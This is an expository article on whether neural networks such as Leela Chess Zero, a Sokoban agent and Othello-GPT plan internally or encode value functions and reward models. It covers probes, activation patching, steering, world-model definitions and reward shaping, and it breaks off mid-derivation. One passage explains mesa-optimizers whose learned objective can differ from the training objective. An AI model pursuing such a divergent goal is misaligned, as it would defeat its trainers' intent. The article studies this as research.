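# Implicit Planning, Value Functions and Reward Models in Neural Networks

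## The question, the networks studied and the tools used

A neural network can learn to choose strong moves in a game, or to predict the next word of a text, without anyone training it to plan. Implicit planning is the hypothesis that such a network still computes some of its own future actions, and that these affect its present output. Researchers have also looked inside networks for an implicit value function, which estimates how good the current situation is, and for an implicit reward model, which encodes which outcomes are good. In each case, "implicit" means that the network computes something internally that it was not trained to output.

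*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a puzzle in which White's only winning move is a knight to g6. The move looks like a blunder, but Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network studied, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, receives the starting position once and returns a probability for every legal move. It never receives the position with the rook on h4, and no search program runs alongside it, yet it prefers the sacrifice. The question is whether the rook move, two moves later, played any part in that preference.

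The choice of move alone does not answer this, because a network could find the sacrifice by recognising a pattern. A reader commenting on Jenner's post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggested that the network may have learnt that a knight on g6 tends to be good when the enemy king is in the corner, another piece guards its escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. A network with that rule would play the same move without representing the checkmate. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the network could be using either very good heuristics or something closer to what human players do when they think ahead. His group argues that this network does look ahead, mainly because interfering with activations tied to the later move disrupts its choice of the earlier one.

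### Rewards, returns and values

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions; in a network, the policy consists of the probabilities it gives to moves or tokens. A reward function says how good a step or an outcome is, whatever the agent goes on to do. The return adds up all the rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ that shrinks the later ones:

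G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for keeping the discount factor γ below 1. If the rewards are bounded, their discounted sum stays finite even when the task never ends. Discounting also matches the ordinary preference for getting things sooner.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function V(s) as the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

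Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent with γ = 0.97 and a reward of −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level. Suppose the last box is two pushes from its target and the agent stands right behind it. The first push earns −0.1 and the second earns −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9. For a policy that pushes twice, the value of the position is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9, or about 10.47, which is also the Q-value of pushing. If the agent instead steps away, comes back and then pushes twice, it earns the 10.9 two steps later, and the Q-value of stepping away is about 9.66.

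Both actions earn −0.1 on the first step, so the reward function does not distinguish them, and their values differ only because of what follows. A push that jams a box in a corner also earns −0.1 immediately, but the level can then no longer be finished, and a hundred such penalties in a row add up to about −3.2 after discounting. Value also depends on the policy. If an agent tosses a coin once to choose between pushing and stepping away, and then plays well, the same position has a value of about 10.07 under the same rewards. Evidence that a network estimates value therefore does not by itself show that it encodes a reward function. In chess and Go the reward is the result of the game, so the value of a position amounts to a forecast of that result.

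### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network, from input to output, through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input.

The chess network in Jenner's study is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the role that words or pieces of words play in a language model, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square. Every layer adds its results to those lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. In this network, a normalising step rescales the total after each addition, which makes some methods of analysis harder to apply. Attention heads, 24 per layer and 360 in all, move information between squares. Each head computes a 64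 × 64 grid of weights that set how much each square draws on every other. Any square can draw on any other, whereas a token in a typical language model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

Output heads, unlike attention heads, are the final parts of the network and produce its trained outputs. The policy head scores every pair of source and target squares, rules out illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head takes the same residual stream as input and returns the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

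Some of the other networks process a grid by convolution, which updates each cell using the cells around it. The Sokoban network is convolutional and also recurrent, so it carries a hidden state from one step of the game to the next. Its three layers run three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation.

### Search as a training target

The complete Leela Chess Zero engine does run a search program, Monte Carlo tree search, and the network learnt from the results of such searches. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the engine follows moves down the tree to a new position, runs the network on it and uses the value estimate to update the estimates for the moves that led there. The policy head provides a first guess about which moves are worth exploring. The search visits a move more often if its first guess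 is high or its predicted result is good, and the engine then plays the most visited move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how search results are used in training. The engine plays against itself, and for each position the policy head learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move. If 600 of 800 visits went to one capture, the target for that capture is 0.75, whatever probability the policy head first gave it. The value head learns to predict the final result of the game. The network in these chess studies learnt from an earlier model's searches, which Jenner and colleagues regard as a similar objective.

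The policy head thus has to reproduce in one forward pass what the search found with many. This target encourages look-ahead, so the chess results are limited evidence about networks trained without such a target. The network need not imitate the search itself, because the target records only the visit counts, not the tree, and any computation that produces the right counts scores equally well.

The resulting network plays good chess without search, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues cite ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess for a bot that uses a slightly smaller network. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full network's policy on Lichess, where it was rated between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. Their bot sampled its first moves from the policy's probabilities to vary the openings, which may account for some of the gap.

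### The networks

Two of the networks have almost the same name. Leela Zero, an open-source re-creation of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, plays Go and is convolutional. Leela Chess Zero plays chess, and the version in the studies above is a transformer. People use "LeelaZero" loosely for both, and the chess papers often shorten the name to "Leela", meaning either the engine or the network alone.

| Network | What it receives | What training asks it to output | What researchers claim is implicit |
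|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | The list of moves so far, without a board | Probabilities for the next legal move | The state of the board |
| Leela Zero (Go) | Both players' stones over the last eight turns, and whose turn it is | Move probabilities that match a search; an estimate of who will win | A judgement of whether a ladder, a long forced chase, will succeed |
| Leela Chess Zero | The board, originally with recent earlier positions | Move probabilities that match a search; probabilities of win, draw and loss | Later moves in the best line of play |
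| Sokoban recurrent network | The level as a grid, plus its own hidden state | Action probabilities that earn a high return; an estimate of that return | A plan of future moves; part of a transition model |
| Language models | The text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Later tokens |

Both Leela networks and the Sokoban network have an output head trained to estimate value accurately. Their win and return estimates are explicit outputs, so they are not evidence of an implicit value function. In the Sokoban network, the policy and the value estimate branch off from the same 256 hidden units, and in the chess network, the policy and value heads take their input from the same residual stream. Value information in these shared layers may therefore serve only as input to the value head. Ignoring the value head during an experiment does not solve this problem, because training has already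 shaped the layers below it. An implicit value in these networks would have to be something the value head does not output, such as a separate estimate for each of several plans.

Othello-GPT has no such head, and its training did not reward good play. Othello is a board game in which a player flips the opponent's discs by enclosing them, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to extend lists of moves with legal ones. They did not give it the rules, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), and the moves in its training games were chosen at random from the legal ones. The best prediction therefore spreads the probability evenly over all legal moves, and according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons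 in OthelloGPT* (2025), the 25-million-parameter network learns to do this. The claim about Othello-GPT is about a world model, an internal representation of the state of the environment, with or without the rules by which that state changes. Jenner told Filan that his own work differs because Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board, whereas the chess network gets the board as input and uses it to play well.

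The Sokoban network is a model-free agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such agents with MuZero, a DeepMind system that runs Monte Carlo tree search over an explicit model of its environment. The Sokoban network has no such model or search program built in, but Bush and colleagues claim that it still forms plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, add that its weights encode part of a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts which state follows an action. The two papers study different trained networks. Bush's receives a symbolic 8 × 8 grid, while Taufeeque's receives a 10 × 10 colour image that includes the outer walls. The layers that first process the board also differ. Agreement between the papers is therefore stronger evidence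 than a second study of the same weights would be, although the papers share an author and both networks belong to the same family, with three recurrent layers that run three times before each action.

Language models are first trained to predict the next token. Jenner and colleagues mention 2023 work by Koyena Pal and others, who partly decoded later tokens from a language model's activations at earlier positions but did not focus on whether that information affects the model's next token. Many language models are then trained with reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning ability comes mainly from that stage. Such a model was not "trained only to predict the next token", so anyone making a claim about what is implicit in it has to specify which training it had.

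### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. The most common kind is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies the activations by learnt weights and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. In the Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues gave their smallest probe the 32 activations belonging to one square. It chose among five options: the four directions in which the next box might leave that square, and "never". Such a probe has 160 weights, too few to work out much of the puzzle itself. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where success would mean that the probe had learnt the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Jenner and colleagues ran theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights for a similar reason. A probe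 can show that the activations contain some information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would have worried about any claim about mechanism.

The logit lens is a similar tool that needs no new training. It applies the network's own output head to an earlier layer's activations to show which move or token the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing. It misses any information that the earlier layer encodes in a form the output head does not decode.

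Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a particular activation. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. In the chess study, the second input was the same position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. To isolate what only the strong network computes, the team looked for changes that ruined the winning move according to that network but hardly altered the output of a much weaker one. They measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. A fall of 2 takes a move from 50% to about 12%. A large fall shows that, for that pair of inputs, the output depended on information in the patched activation. Researchers still have to interpret what that information was about, and a different change to the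 board could make other activations look important.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. The component can be very small. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one entry in the 64 × 64 grid of one attention head and compared the effect with that of zeroing the other 4,095. Ablation shows that performance depends on a component, but the component may never be zero in normal use, in which case the damage is weak evidence about its function. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their 2025 paper by erasing only what a part of the hidden state had stored from earlier steps. The network recomputed the rest from the current board, so its activations stayed closer to those in training.

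Steering pushes behaviour in a chosen direction. In their 2024 paper Taufeeque and colleagues turned their probes around for this purpose. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for "up", the probe's reading is the sum of products h·p. They made the smallest change to h that lifts the reading to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

If the reading is 2 and α is 30, the formula adds just enough of the "up" direction to raise the reading by 28; a reading already above 30 doesn't change. The researchers then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. A success shows that the direction can control behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily uses it to do so. A high α could make the agent act at random, and a low one could have no effect. This approach gave no clear result in the chess network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting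 a probe's direction often made play worse, but that arbitrary changes to the activations had similarly big effects.

Researchers can also interpret the weights directly and change them. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues identified a group of weights that extend planned paths across the Sokoban board. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The result covers a single level, but it fits a prediction drawn from the weights, that stronger path extension should hold longer paths together. Reading weights shows what a component does to any input that reaches it, whereas patching shows only what happens on the inputs tested. Reading weights is also slow, and more practical in a network of 1.29 million parameters than in one of 109 million.

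## What would count as an internal plan, value function or reward model

Probes and interventions can show that a network holds some piece of information and that its output depends on it. Whether that information counts as a plan, a value or a reward is partly a matter of definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed the cap did the search and the cap itself runs none.

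Training a network is also a search, through possible settings of its weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If the resulting network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and they call the criterion its search uses the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, so it can differ from the objective used in training. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An internal search for red things would do as well in training as a search for doors, and the two would lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Researchers have since claimed that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer.

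A behavioural objective, the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's actions, is a weaker notion. Hubinger and colleagues point out that arguably everything has one. For example, a brick maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else. Finding an objective that fits a network's choices is therefore no evidence that the network represents that objective. Many different reward functions can also fit the same choices.

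### A lookup table that copies a search

Suppose a chess program searches every position that could arise, and someone records its chosen moves in a table. Following the table produces the same moves as running the program. In the position with the knight sacrifice, the program examined the pawn capture and the checkmate by the rook, but the table's row for that position contains only the knight's move. The rook's move is in another row, which isn't used to choose the knight's move. Looking up a row involves no alternatives or scores. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly hold that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

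The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence because of how it produces the answers. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's failing to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. This dispute matters less for search than for intelligence, because "search", as Hubinger's group uses it, describes a process, while people can reasonably disagree about whether "intelligent" describes behaviour or a process.

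No real network could store a table for all of chess, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this observation into a test. A finite number of trials can never exclude a table, because a table could contain exactly the answers tried. But the table has to grow with the number of trials, while a program that computes the answers keeps the same length. With n trials, all with different inputs and outputs, even a perfectly compressed table needs 2n entries of log₂(2n) bits each:

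minimum table size = 2n × log₂(2n) bits

If a black box holds a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are enough to rule out a lookup table, because a table of those answers would take about 10,011 bits. The chess network has 109 million parameters of 32 bits each, or about 3.5 billion bits in total. A table covering 130 million different positions would need more than that just to store the positions, so a network of this size that answers correctly on that many positions is doing something other than looking them up.

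A strong chess network's size and results do not show that it searches. It could mix calculation with a table, as a program does when it squares the last digit of a number by computing the digit and then looking up the square in a table of ten rows. It could also consist of many short rules. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, where an agent that always keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the end. This rule works in mazes the agent has never seen, and it involves no planning. The post discusses the conditions under which good performance would imply a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. It suggests a limit on program length to exclude tables, but does not prove the theorem.

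Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favour search over such rules. Training can supply P bits of optimization. Building a network that performs x bits of search each time it runs uses up f(x) of them, and the rest has to be spread over N kinds of situation that each need their own policy. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more bit of search adds 1 to this total and subtracts f′(x)/N, so more search raises the total when N is greater than f′(x). If each extra bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training, search is better than ready-made rules for 10,000 kinds of situation but not for 100. The model makes simplifications that its inventors call questionable, and it doesn't address whether gradient descent can find the search. It does give a reason to look for search in games such as chess, where most positions are new.

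### The trouble with "search"

Hubinger's group concedes that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. NicholasKees and janus (2022) make a similar complaint about "search" in *Searching for Search*. Most people would call Monte Carlo tree search or A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, search, but they disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent count. The clear cases generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine the set.

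People often solve problems without starting from a list of candidate actions. Expert chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and they may look for threats that any good plan has to answer before they consider particular moves. A network that worked like this might have no list of candidate moves for researchers to find. An experiment that looks for candidates with linear probes tests only whether they exist in a form that linear probes can read. NicholasKees and janus warn that a negative result is weak evidence about whether the network plans.

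A looser definition is too broad. If search means narrowing many possibilities down to a few, then the lookup table would qualify, and so would an image classifier, since it reduces an enormous range of pictures to one label.

The transformer architecture also gives reason to doubt that a long search runs within one forward pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a layer cannot pass information back to itself. If a search needs to evaluate positions at five successive stages, the network has to learn the evaluation five times, in different layers, whereas a recurrent network such as the Sokoban agent can reuse the same weights. These constraints make textbook tree search less likely in the chess transformer, but they do not rule out a short or compressed form of search.

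### A ladder of claims about planning

It is easier to test narrower claims than to ask whether a network "searches". For the knight sacrifice, they run from weak to strong:

1. The network represents a future action. While it computes its choice of the knight's move, its activations contain the rook's move to h4.
2. The representation forms before it is needed. The rook's move is present early enough to affect the choice of the knight's move.
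3. Changing the representation changes the present action. If researchers remove or replace the rook's move, the network's preference for the sacrifice changes accordingly.
4. The network represents alternatives. Its activations also contain continuations that it rejects.
5. The network evaluates the alternatives and compares them. Each has some kind of score, and changing a score can change which move the network prefers.

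Look-ahead requires nothing beyond claim 3, but search requires both claims 4 and 5. A network can look ahead without searching if it uses pattern recognition to pick one promising line of play and follows only that line.

To show that a network represents a future action, researchers have to distinguish what will happen from what could happen. In chess, for example, a probe that seems to have found a rook's next move may only have detected that the rook can reach h4. To tell the two apart, researchers need test positions in which the rook can move to h4 but goes elsewhere in the best line.

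"Before it is needed" means an earlier layer of the same forward pass in the chess transformer, an earlier step of the game in Sokoban, and an earlier token in a language model. Timing matters because the chess network might choose the knight's move first and compute the consequences afterward. Those consequences would still be useful to its value head, which has to estimate the result of the game.

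Interventions provide better evidence of an internal plan if they have specific effects, beyond making the network play worse. The evidence is much stronger if replacing the network's representation of one future move with another makes it choose the first step toward the new move. Researchers have proposed operational criteria of this kind for planned words in language models.

Finding two continuations in a network's activations does not show that the network compares them. A network that assigns some probability to each of two moves may carry traces of both without choosing between them. Whether a network searches is also separate from how far ahead it looks. A network that represents the position after each legal move, scores those positions and picks the best one is searching, though only one move deep. Following a single line for seven moves is look-ahead but not search, because no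 alternatives are compared.

### A map of the world is not a plan

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a formal definition of a world model. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input that the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into internal activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

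g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. In Othello-GPT, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is the board. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could do the modelling itself.

Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Word co-occurrence statistics already contain rough linear patterns for relations such as country and capital, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the model learned it in this sense. The chess transformer receives the board as input, so its representation of the current board does not meet the condition.

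A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output, and *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues illustrate the causal condition with a network that an earlier group trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed this neuron at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron does not determine the next character, so this world model is causal but not complete.

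The definition concerns the state of the world and deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. A network could therefore satisfy every condition without ever representing a future move, much as a person can have an accurate map of a city without having a route in mind. A network could also represent a sequence of moves without satisfying the conditions, as a person can memorise a list of turns without having a map. A transition model comes closer to planning because it predicts what each action would lead to, but the network still has to use those predictions to choose an action.

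The same conditions are useful for plans if the future action replaces the current state. The learned condition then means comparing the probe with one on the raw board, and the emergent condition requires the probe to find more than can be inferred from the network's output. For example, after most captures in chess the obvious next move is a recapture, so a representation of the next move may follow almost automatically from a representation of the present move.

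### Four rooms and a closed door

A small example shows how planning, value and reward differ. Four rooms, A, B, C and G, are in a row. An agent moves one room at a time and receives a reward of 1 for entering G, where the task ends, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent always moves toward G, the values are V(C) = 1, V(B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

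Now someone closes the door between B and C and opens a longer route, from A through two new rooms, D and E, to C. The agent learns about both changes at once but has not yet walked the new route.

A planner can recompute the values with value iteration, an algorithm that Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, write as

Vₜ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vₜ(s′)]

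R is the reward function, P is the transition model, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. If every value starts at 0, the first round gives C a value of 1, because one step from C earns the reward. The second round gives E 0.9, the third gives D 0.81, the fourth gives A 0.729, and the fifth gives B 0.656, since an agent in B now has to go back through A. The planner in A turns toward D immediately.

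| Room | Value before the change | Recomputed value | Stored value just after the change | Reward for the best next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | – | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| E | – | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that only stores values and walks to the neighbouring room with the highest value still goes from A to B, where it finds the door closed and has to turn back. It can update its values by temporal-difference learning, which moves the stored value of a room toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next room. If each update closes half the gap, the step back to A lowers V(B) from 0.9 to 0.8145. That is still far above the 0 stored for D, so the agent returns to B. The values of A and B shrink with each trip but never fall below 0, so the agent discovers the new route only if it sometimes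 tries a room with a lower stored value.

The reward model stays the same and is still correct, since entering G still earns 1 and everything else earns 0. An agent in A cannot choose between its two possible steps using the reward model alone, because both earn 0. The agent also needs either values or a plan.

Psychologists have used changes like these to study animals since Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) divides the experiments into two types. In reward revaluation, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, and in a detour task, which places connect. An animal that adjusts on the first trial, before it could relearn the whole path, cannot be relying on stored values alone.

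Adjusting to a new reward is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that stores a successor representation, which is how often it expects to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. In the four rooms, an agent that starts in A expects to reach C after two steps, which gives C a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The agent multiplies this weight by the reward of 1 for stepping from C into G to get V(A) = 0.81. If the reward doubles, V(A) becomes 1.62 at once, without planning. If the door closes, C keeps its weight of 0.81 until the agent has walked the new paths, so the agent still goes to the closed door.

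In the simulations, an agent using the successor representation handled a newly placed reward but failed the detour. An agent with stored values failed both tasks, even when it could look one step ahead. A full planner would pass both. No choice of parameters let an agent pass a test it had failed. Evidence of planning therefore requires changing the transitions as well as the rewards.

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of experiments has found that animals respond to a change in the value of an outcome after moderate training but not after very long training. In a typical test, described in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had learnt to press a lever for a flavoured drink first spent 45 minutes drinking either that flavour or a different one. Mice with limited training then pressed less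 if they had just had their fill of the flavour they had earned by pressing. The same lever press can thus come from an expectation of the outcome at one stage of training and from habit at another.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a human version of the test that separates the two kinds of change. Participants first saw two three-picture sequences, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they chose between the two opening pictures. They had not seen these pictures since the change, so direct relearning could not explain a correct choice.

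Such tests need care with neural networks because a closed door usually appears in the network's input, which makes it a new state rather than a hidden change to an old one. If training included many layouts with closed doors, the network may have learnt good values for those layouts and could take the detour immediately without planning at the time. The test is stronger when the new layout differs from those in training, and stronger still when researchers can see the network's representation of the route change.

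### Predicting success and preferring it

An internal quantity is a candidate for an implicit value function if it tracks expected return. It should be high where later rewards are high, even when the next reward is zero, and it should change with the policy and the transitions. In the four rooms, the reading for A should start at 0.81 and, in a network that recomputes values, fall to 0.729 when the route becomes longer. Researchers also have to rule out simpler quantities that correlate with value. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study in which linear probes trained on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could predict "king safety". They point out that such a probe might have picked up something related, such as the number of pieces on the board. A probe for winning chances could likewise be detecting which side has more pieces. In a network with a trained value output, the emergent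 condition of Li and colleagues also excludes anything that a simple function can compute from that output.

A network can estimate success without acting to achieve it. For example, a network trained to predict the moves in records of human games would benefit from estimating who is winning, because people who are losing may take more risks. Its estimate could be accurate for both players without the network favouring either. An estimate counts as a value function that guides choice only if the network chooses an option more often when researchers raise the estimate for that option. If raising it changes the network's forecast of who will win but not its choices, the estimate is just a prediction of success.

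A reward model has to score outcomes, and the scores should stay fixed when only the policy or the transitions change. Staying fixed is not enough, because the stored values also stayed fixed just after the door closed. The two differ at B, where the stored value is 0.9 but stepping in from A earns no reward. The best test therefore checks both what the quantity is before the change and what happens to it afterward. If the experimenter instead changes what G is worth, the reward model has to change, and a network that plans with it should act on the change immediately.

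Researchers could look for evidence that the network uses its reward model by changing only that model. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for "retargetability", which means that a search can be given a new target while the rest of it stays the same. In the four rooms, researchers might change the internal score so that reaching E is worth more than reaching G. If the agent then finds its way to E from any room, the score works as a goal. Steering that only makes an action more likely would not have this effect, because an agent steered to walk right would do so even in B, where the door is closed.

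In Hubinger's definition, the mesa-objective would be a reward model, or some other scoring rule, that an internal search uses. A network could estimate value accurately without such a search. It could also look ahead without an explicit reward model if it had learnt which continuations usually turn out well.

### Distilled search and "implicit planners"

A network can learn the results of a search without learning to search. In the four rooms, a planner could work out the best direction for A, B and C, and a network could learn to answer "right" in each. The network would then contain the search's result as a policy, and it would still answer "right" in A after the door closed. Training on thousands of layouts favors a more general method, which might be a search but might also be a rule such as following the left-hand wall. Leela's training on search results likewise doesn't settle whether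 it learned to search.

The phrase "implicit planner" also has an older meaning. Deac and colleagues use "implicit planning" for architectures whose designers build in a bias toward planning and then train the policy by model-free reinforcement learning. An early example is *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), which embeds a "planning module" in a neural network. On a grid, the states reachable in one step are the neighbouring cells, and a convolution updates each cell from its neighbours. A stack of these updates can therefore imitate value iteration, with parameters learned in training.

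Other designs in this family learn to predict the states that follow each action, attach a predicted reward and value to each state, and run value iteration on the result. Deac and colleagues call a weakness of these designs an algorithmic bottleneck. If the agent has too little experience to predict rewards and values well, even a perfect planning algorithm works from wrong numbers. Their network, XLVIN, represents each imagined state as a long list of numbers instead of reducing it to a single reward and value. One component learns to predict the next state. The researchers train another beforehand to imitate steps of value iteration on artificial problems, then freeze it. XLVIN expands every action for a few steps, and in their experiments performance stopped improving at a depth of four or less.

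These parts of XLVIN are explicit in the sense used for Leela and the Sokoban agent, because the designers trained one to predict transitions and another to reproduce value iteration. Hubinger and colleagues treat a related system, TreeQN, as an optimizer by design, and use it to illustrate what an ordinary network might learn without that design. A built-in planner may still plan poorly after training. The reward-based updates that improve XLVIN's policy also change its transition model and could make the predicted states less realistic, so Deac and colleagues separately checked how closely the network's computations matched value iteration.

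## Reward functions calculated from a policy's probabilities

Language model researchers often use the phrase "implicit reward model" to mean a reward function under which the probabilities that a model gives to its outputs would be optimal. They calculate it from those probabilities, without examining the inside of the network. Such a reward function always exists, because the same behaviour is compatible with many different rewards.

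### Many rewards for one policy

Any policy is optimal for some reward function. If an agent always steps left, a reward of 1 for each step left and 0 for anything else makes that policy optimal. The brick in the previous section had an objective of this kind. A reward of 0 for everything also works, because it makes every policy optimal.

Less trivial rewards can also differ widely and lead to the same policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for a change now known as potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds the difference between the next state's potential and the present one's:

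r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When an agent leaves a state, it loses the shaping reward it gained by entering, so shaping changes the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

In the four rooms of the previous section, suppose room B has a potential of 5 and the others have 0. Entering B then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. A visit from A adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 to the return. Without the penalty for leaving, an agent could collect 4.5 repeatedly by walking back and forth between A and B, and it would never go to G. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that are not differences of potentials.

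Now suppose each room's potential equals its value: 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B, 1 for C and 0 for G. Every step toward G, including the last, then earns exactly 0. A step from B back to A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and a step from C back to B earns −0.19. The shaped reward therefore looks like a penalty for turning back, although the original reward was only for entering G. The agent takes the same path to G under both rewards, so an observer who sees only the path cannot tell which one the designer used.

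Observing how the agent learns may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original reward but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad category of policies they behave indistinguishably. An extra reward in one agent can therefore correspond to an initial value estimate in another.

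Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any change beyond rescaling and shaping may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies and offers a framework for explaining why behaviour in several tasks leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than behaviour in one.

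### From values to probabilities

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value reveals which action that is, but not by how much it is better. The calculations below therefore assume an agent that also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), multiplied by a number τ called the temperature. In state s the agent chooses the probabilities π(a|s), which have to sum to 1, so as to maximise

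Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. Adding a little probability to action a changes the sum at a rate of Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) − τ, so this rate has to be the same for every action. The expression in square brackets is then also the same for every action. If we call it V(s) and rearrange, we get the soft-optimal policy:

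log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

V(s) is also the maximum, because a quantity that is the same for every action equals its own average. It is a "soft" value, which counts entropy bonuses as well as rewards. Since the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0 and a temperature τ of 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%, and V is about 1.31. Lowering τ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. An observer who sees probabilities of 73% and 27% and knows that τ is 1 can infer that the Q-values differ by 1, but not whether they are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. If the observer doesn't know τ, the difference could be any positive number.

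When each action leads to a single next state, the Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of that state, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). Substituting this into the policy equation gives

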